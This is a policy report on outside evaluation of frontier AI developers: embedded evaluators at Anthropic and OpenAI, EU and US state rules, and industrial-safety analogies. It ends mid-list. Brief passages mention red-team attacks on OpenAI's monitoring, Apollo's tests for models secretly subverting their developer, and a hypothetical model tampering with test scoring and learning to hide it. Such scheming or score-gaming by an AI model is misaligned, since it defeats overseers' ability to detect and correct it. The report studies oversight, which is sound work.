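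Evaluators also have things worth stealing, such as access to unreleased models and transcripts of dangerous answers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strict login rules, a list of approved devices and software, and controls on which transcripts each researcher can read. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time.

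A virologist working alone at a university would struggle to match those precautions. Developers therefore have to choose from an even smaller group of outsiders or have outsiders test on the company's own computers.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic pledged to take in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

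Negotiations were difficult at first. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, and on 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

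Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its examiners.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up.

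| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic has set four conditions for outsiders who evaluate frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators at the first level don't meet the last condition. SecureBio, which is at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is awkward that the outside reviewer of this chapter has the weakest right to publish, because Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 depends heavily on experts in that field. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access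 and freedom after the review.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In October, it was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

A study that METR published on 5 November shows how much outside testers can gain from inside access and lose through redaction. The study examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

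METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

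This bears on Anthropic's finding, in the Opus 5.5 system card, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. After the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold. METR's range is too wide to prove this, but in eleven weeks with company records, METR gathered evidence that it couldn't have got from its ten-day test of Opus 5.5.

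Readers can't examine most of that evidence, so they have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, since a report meant to warn about rapid progress shouldn't contribute to it.

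The embedded team should face fewer redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish described the November study, in which Anthropic could redact anything, as separate from the embedded programme. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can redact only narrow categories of information that it has defined in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If that list is complete, Anthropic could hardly have used these terms to remove most of the evidence about what was driving the speed-up. However, NDTV describes the same three categories as information METR can't see, so the redaction rules may cover something else.

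The team's size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread.

METR had already run into this problem at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company after the Hugging Face attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all, even splitting them evenly and working eight hours a day, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute.

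Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt later said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with excellent access, an outside team can have too few people to make use of it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

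On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a different assignment, according to ITPro and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Assessor | Assignment | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
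| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |

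METR and OpenAI also plan a broader test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they haven't agreed on its scope. In an earlier test of this kind, whose results METR published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March.

Apollo's assignment is described in the most detail. Its researchers will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The researchers will get training checkpoints, training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

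OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and will list questions it couldn't assess.

Stricter rules apply to what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or if Apollo establishes it in some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If the monitor's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it may tell readers that the company declined and explain how this limits its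 conclusions.

The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a second-hand story. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but undocumented account out of the report. How often this happens will be clear only if Apollo counts the refusals.

### Whether this is employee-level access

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

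OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern about management therefore can't raise it privately. A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately.

Former employees have made similar complaints. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, said he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, since Altman had already promised more access. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage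 other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, although he welcomes the help. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had asked for, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

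OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Six people with four months and one well-defined subject may learn more than six people free to look at everything. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, considers the agreements a reasonable first step, but they are still not what Altman promised. An assessor with a fixed scope who finds something worrying in one project may have to stop there, while an employee can ask a colleague about another project.

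OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and provides for an external auditor. OpenAI describes the relevant commitment as one to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could meet that commitment with a few short reviews, but Altman's pledge would require continuing access to OpenAI's people and systems. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge.

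### From the finished model to the training run

The embedded programmes move some outside scrutiny to an earlier stage. METR warned in January 2025 that testing before public release wasn't enough, and the Hugging Face attack later happened during a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments will focus on models during training and internal use.

Access to a model's training also helps testers explain what they find. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier checkpoints for deception and sabotage before OpenAI released the model. Such tests can show that a model misbehaves but may not show why.

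Suppose a finished model tampers with the scoring in 8% of programming tasks. An outsider who sees only that model can report the rate. An assessor who also has ten checkpoints might find that the rate was 1% until the seventh, then rose quickly. The training records might show that, between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, the developer added tasks in which tampering earned full marks. The developer could then correct those tasks instead of training the finished model to hide the tampering. If it corrected them early enough, the next model might never learn to tamper.

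Embedded assessors need to be engineers who understand training, and they may be unable to judge an answer about a pathogen. Domain experts are therefore still needed before a release, especially when a new model has gained abilities in their field.

An outside assessment can also cover a company rather than a single model, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what METR could disclose in a public one. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, regardless of the companies' release schedules, so a model that a company uses for six months without releasing it would still get some outside attention.

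OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. It could compare ten models' test results with OpenAI's decisions about releasing them. If models with poor results were released as quickly as the rest, the tests would be having little effect, however well designed they were. Testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch, and a review of the tests alone would have missed the decision to overrule the testers.

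The value of such a comparison would depend on which cases Transluce could publish. In its first assessment, it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. If the same rule applied in 2027, the public would read about models that OpenAI released despite its testers' concerns, but not about any that it withheld because of them.

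## Laws that require outside evaluation, certification or audit

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their embedded assessors. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have begun to require outside scrutiny, but their rules differ in which models or products they cover, what outside assessors must do and how often. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires outsiders to test the most advanced models before release, though companies choose whether to sign it. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of developers' procedures from 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their own assessments but not to hire anyone to check them.

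### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that places extra duties on companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the market. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The companies, called providers, must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but they can use their own staff or outsiders.

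The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove that they do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

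The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, the signatory must both evaluate the model and have qualified independent evaluators do so, unless an exception applies. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. They must not depend on the signatory financially or be under its control. An evaluator that gets most of its income from the signatory seems to fail this requirement, but it is less clear how the Code treats an evaluator that has the signatory as one of many paying clients.

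Evaluators should also get enough access, information and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. SecureBio got four with GPT-6 Astra. The 20 days aren't a fixed minimum, and other evaluators may have had longer, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code.

Outside evaluators don't have to be red-teamers, since red-teaming is only one of the methods that Samwald and colleagues list, along with question sets and uplift studies. A signatory's evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the Code doesn't specify how much of this testing outsiders should do, or whether people or software should write the prompts.

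The signatory decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and commits to release the model only if it is. It sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, normally by the release date. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check some of the evidence themselves. A signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model if it needs more information.

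Some outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts for testing before release are much stricter, requiring evaluators to get its written approval to publish.

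### When a signatory can skip outside evaluation

The first exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatory compares the new model with a reference model, which must have either completed the Code's full risk assessment or gone on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies for the exception if it meets three conditions:

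1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

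The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model could need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Skipping the biological weapons tests would save virologists' time.

The third condition addresses a weakness in the argument that a less capable model needs less testing. If the Code had applied to GPT-4.1, OpenAI couldn't have relied only on its argument that o3 was more capable. It would also have had to explain why GPT-4.1's much lower score on a jailbreak test didn't materially increase the risk. OpenAI might have succeeded, since a model that can't help much with a weapon does little extra harm by answering questions about one.

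If a model released under the exception went through the rest of the assessment, the signatory can apparently use it as the reference for the next model. Minor gains could therefore add up over several releases without an outside test, unless the signatory always compares new versions with the last externally tested model.

The second exception applies when a signatory can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still fails to appoint anyone, it can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable and justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

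This exception is necessary, because otherwise a shortage of virologists could block every new model. But a company could also benefit from it by making evaluators a poor offer. The Code doesn't set a minimum fee or standard contract terms, so qualified evaluators might refuse the work because the company wants too much control over what they publish. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer to distinguish such refusals from a real shortage.

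### Lighter tests and six-monthly updates

Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in a document for the AI Office. A trigger could be a period of time, an amount of training, or a new group of users. The lighter tests can be fully automated, and a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

A signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Reasons could include more training, new tools, a serious incident or a better method of testing. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies, so experts don't have to repeat every test.

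Even without such a reason, the AI Office must get an updated report at least every six months on each of the signatory's most capable models. There are three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the signatory has identified.

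Six months is long compared with recent release schedules. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within about five months, and each new model needs its own assessment before release. The six-monthly update therefore matters more for a company that keeps one flagship model on the market for a year while adding capabilities to it.

### OpenAI's version of the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and serves as the safety framework that California law requires. It keeps the Code's main features, but much of its wording is looser.

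| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly review | Give the AI Office an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| No update because the model is stable | Abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed | Abilities haven't "materially changed" |
| No update because a better model is coming | The signatory will release it in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release it in less than a month |
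| No update because the model is similarly safe or safer | Allowed if true for every identified risk | Allowed, with a reference to the Code |
| Lighter tests | Required at suitable trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Outside evaluators | Required before release, unless an exception applies | OpenAI "may" seek their help |

The second row matters for products such as dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra. Putting an existing model into an agent can give it new tools and more time to act without making the model more capable. A change in tools is enough to rule out the Code's first exception. The exception in the OpenAI framework depends only on abilities, although a new product that materially increases risk is a separate reason to update the report.

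OpenAI says lighter tests could be triggered by the release of an updated model or by a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has released an updated model, but the second trigger depends on what OpenAI's staff notice.

The framework is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. A good argument for this is that an influence campaign involves many accounts and is hard to recreate in a test. But the Code still requires an evaluation before release, normally with outside evaluators.

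The AI Office gets the full version of a signatory's framework, which may be stricter than the public summary, so the loose wording doesn't show that OpenAI does less than the Code requires. But outsiders can't hold OpenAI to terms they haven't seen.

### High-risk products under the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate category for high-risk systems, defined mainly by their use. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk in this sense just because it is powerful, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model may be selling a high-risk system.

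The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. In most cases the provider can do the assessment itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules are as follows:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, grading students or scoring people's credit | The provider |
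| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that fully follow officially recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which such standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully followed them | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | Ordinarily the notified body for that product |

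The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, an independent certifier. A company can therefore sell a system that rejects job applicants without an outside assessment. The Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment under its own law. Medical devices, for example, get an outside certifier usually because medical law already required one.

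Even a notified body may do little testing of its own. For biometric systems, it examines the provider's technical documents and quality management procedures. It must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's, and it can ask for access to the trained model if it has no other reasonable way to verify compliance. But it can refuse a certificate, which an evaluator under the Code of Practice cannot do.

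A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change in its intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Providers can avoid repeat assessments by describing future changes in the first one. For example, a system that keeps learning from new data can change in the ways its provider specified there without being substantially modified. A system with a notified body's certificate also needs periodic checks. The certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products.

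None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Illinois: an annual audit of procedures

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must define its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the law doesn't sort these companies' models into further tiers by what they can do.

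Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York do not require such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three states' laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026).

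Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own safety framework. The details here come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It reports any material departures from the requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the rules. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

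Illinois also requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that. The engrossed bill leaves each developer to explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

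The audit could still make some promises of outside testing enforceable. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 days for biology testing of each new flagship model, but gives them only four. The auditor should report this as a departure from the framework. If the developer had written only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor would have no departure to report. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer with a vague framework faces less risk of a penalty than one that makes specific promises and breaks them.

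### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models. In September 2026, the state added SB 813, which sets up a system for approving outside assessors, called independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations by 1 January 2028. Approved organisations will report to the agency and the legislature each year.

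The law doesn't require developers to hire an outside assessor. In a press release, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the system a "voluntary flexible framework". An early draft offered developers a legal benefit for taking part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The official summary of the final law doesn't include this presumption. Developers might still pay for an assessment because customers or insurers want one, but the law gives them little direct reason to.

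Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject that day. The other appears to be AB 1405, which deals with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, it proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

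In that earlier version, "audit" had a very broad meaning. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as covering both checks that a system complied with state law and assessments against an advanced safety standard. A safety assessment could include expert red-teaming, while a compliance check could be done from documents. A customer told that a model had been independently audited would need to know which kind of audit it was.

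New York's RAISE Act doesn't require outsiders to test a developer's models or audit its procedures. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the RAISE Act and California's frontier law as relying on assessment and disclosure, whereas Illinois adds independent verification.

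### The same model and a small update

In a hypothetical example, a developer with revenue of $2 billion releases a model called Juniper in September 2028. The developer has signed the EU Code, trained Juniper with more than 10²⁶ operations, and never sold a more capable model. In December, it releases Juniper 1.1, which has a friendlier tone and makes fewer formatting mistakes. The new version has the same safeguards as the original and scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities.

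Two other companies build products on Juniper. One product ranks job applicants, and the other helps doctors read X-rays and needs a notified body's approval as a medical device.

| Rule | Juniper, September | Juniper 1.1, December |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders test the model for each risk, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators | No outside test if version 1.1 is similarly safe or safer |
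| AI Act, recruitment tool | The tool's provider assesses it | A new self-assessment only after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, X-ray tool | A notified body assesses it | A new outside assessment only after a substantial modification |
| Illinois | The developer publishes a report, and the next annual audit covers its procedures | A new report only if the developer counts the update as substantial; the same annual audit |
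| California | The developer publishes a report and may choose to hire an outside assessor | A new report only after a substantial modification |
| New York | The developer publishes a report | A new report only after a substantial modification |

The small update therefore needs no new outside test of Juniper under any of these rules, but companies that build products on the model may have more work. If the developer automatically replaces the old version of Juniper with the new one, the recruitment tool could start ranking applicants differently even though its provider has changed nothing. The provider would have to check whether the tool still meets the Act's requirements, or arrange to keep using the old version until it had done so.

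Now suppose version 1.1 also lets Juniper operate laboratory equipment. Its scores are the same, but it can now carry out steps it could previously only describe. Under the Code, this would probably count as a materially different way to cause biological harm, so the developer would need a new full assessment, with outside biologists, before releasing the feature. In Illinois, the developer would have to publish a report if it considered the change substantial. The auditor might not arrive until the following spring and could then check only whether the developer had followed its own rules.

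### Cost and delay

Slaughter and May report that technology industry bodies called the Code's external risk assessments "burdensome". Industry groups also argued during the drafting that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, so the Code shouldn't require external testing. The annual audits in Illinois remained contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary.

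The fees are probably not the main problem. If five people spent 20 eight-hour days on each of the Code's four risks, they would work 3,200 hours, which would cost $640,000 at $200 an hour. That is about 0.13% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the Illinois audit becomes compulsory.

Delay could be a much bigger burden, because 20 business days is a large part of the time between Anthropic's recent releases. Testing a nearly final checkpoint can shorten the delay, and the exception for similarly safe models covers many smaller updates.

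The legal objection is stronger, because the Act leaves the choice of tester open. But signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that prefers internal testing can try to persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate. The final Code also gave industry some of what it wanted. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for enough independent expert testing before deployment, by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final version includes the two exceptions and no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester.

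### Too few evaluators

The Code's drafting team assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each release four models a year and every model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of four risks, that makes 160 evaluations a year. If each takes 20 business days, a team working 220 days a year could complete 11, so the world would need about 15 teams. If half the models qualified as similarly safe, eight teams would be enough.

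This is harder to manage than it sounds because a group that tests cyberattacks can't take over a biology evaluation. The work could also grow quickly. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Two hundred models would require 800 evaluations and about 73 teams. The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties would apply only to the most advanced models.

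They also worried about a shortage of regulators, and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. Without enough such staff, the office might have nobody who could check a company's claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

A legal duty to use outside evaluators may help create a supply of them, because organisations are more likely to train specialists and build secure facilities if they can expect regular work. California's approval system might also help developers find competent assessors. But both would take years, and until then developers may often use the Code's second exception.

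### Audits that become formal exercises

A company can pass a compliance audit with a weak plan. In Illinois, the developer writes the plan and chooses and pays the auditor. The engrossed bill lets the auditor recommend better ways to comply but doesn't require an opinion on whether the developer's tests are good enough. An annual audit may also encourage a developer to replace clear promises with vague ones.

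Illinois law provides some safeguards. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so readers can see if it has dropped a promise. It must also publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's review of internal controls could reveal problems that a test of the model would miss, such as a safety official who has no real power to delay a launch.

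No audit is due before 2028, so it is too early to know whether the audits will work. Legislators could reduce the risk of superficial audits by requiring the auditor to pick a few of the developer's tests at random and have outside specialists repeat them. A developer that releases four models a year and tests each for four risks would have 16 sets of results. If the auditor chose two sets at random, each of the 16 would have a one-in-eight chance of being checked, and the developer couldn't know in advance which ones would be.

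## Industrial safety and banking: fixed rules that match the tester to the risk

Illinois will require the same kind of audit from every large AI developer, and the EU requires a notified body's approval for only some AI products. Rules in two older fields, industrial safety and banking, match the examiner to the risk in more detail. An international standard for industrial control systems requires a more independent assessor as the danger increases. EU law requires important banks to undergo realistic cyberattack tests every few years and specifies when outsiders must run them.

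### Choosing an assessor under IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions (IEC, 2010). According to the guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a safety function keeps a risk at an accepted level. For example, a sensor and a valve might cut off the fuel when a boiler overheats.

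Engineers analyse the hazards to determine how reliable each safety function must be, then give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail in fewer than one in ten emergencies at SIL 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

The SIL also determines who may assess the system. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains the rule in the standard's 2010 edition. Yokogawa makes safety systems and sells assessments of them. An early draft of the standard, IEC (1997), has the same pattern.

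| Level | Minimum assessor | Preferred assessor if the system is new or complex |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent person can work alongside the designers but has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments doing that work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

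Suppose a packing line stops when someone opens a guard, and the worst likely injury is a bruised hand. If the hazard analysis rates this function SIL 1, an engineer from the same factory who had no part in the design can assess it. Suppose instead that a shutdown system is the last barrier against a gas leak that could kill hundreds of people in a nearby town. If the analysis rates it SIL 4, only an independent organisation can assess it. If the same system also performed a SIL 1 function, the SIL 4 rule would still apply, because the most demanding function determines the assessor.

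At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the IEC draft recommends the more independent assessor if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the system is unusually complex, new or unstandardised. A company that uses a less independent assessor than the draft recommends should record its reasons.

Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces guidance from the standard's publisher, explains that a large company's internal safety organisation can count as an independent organisation if it has separate management and resources. A small company may have to hire an outsider even when the rule calls only for an independent person. Microsoft's AI Red Team is separate from the product groups, so it might count as an independent department, but it would need separate management and resources to count as an independent organisation.

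The assessor must have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. Assessment continues throughout development, and at least one assessment must take place before the hazard exists, for instance before a chemical plant starts up. At the end, the assessor recommends accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes a functional safety assessment from an audit, which checks whether people followed the safety procedures. An assessor also judges whether the safety requirements are complete and strict enough. An assessment should therefore expose a weak test plan that a compliance audit can miss.

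Companies still get the independence rule wrong. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that assessors who are independent enough for SIL 2 may not be independent enough for SIL 3. Many companies notice this late in a project, when their assessors already belong to the team delivering the system. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it benefits from the stricter reading, but the table supports its point.

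### Attacks on live banking systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates a realistic attacker and tries to break into the company's systems. Each test must cover several or all of the company's critical or important functions and take place on live systems, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*.

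The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines who must undergo these tests. The list includes:

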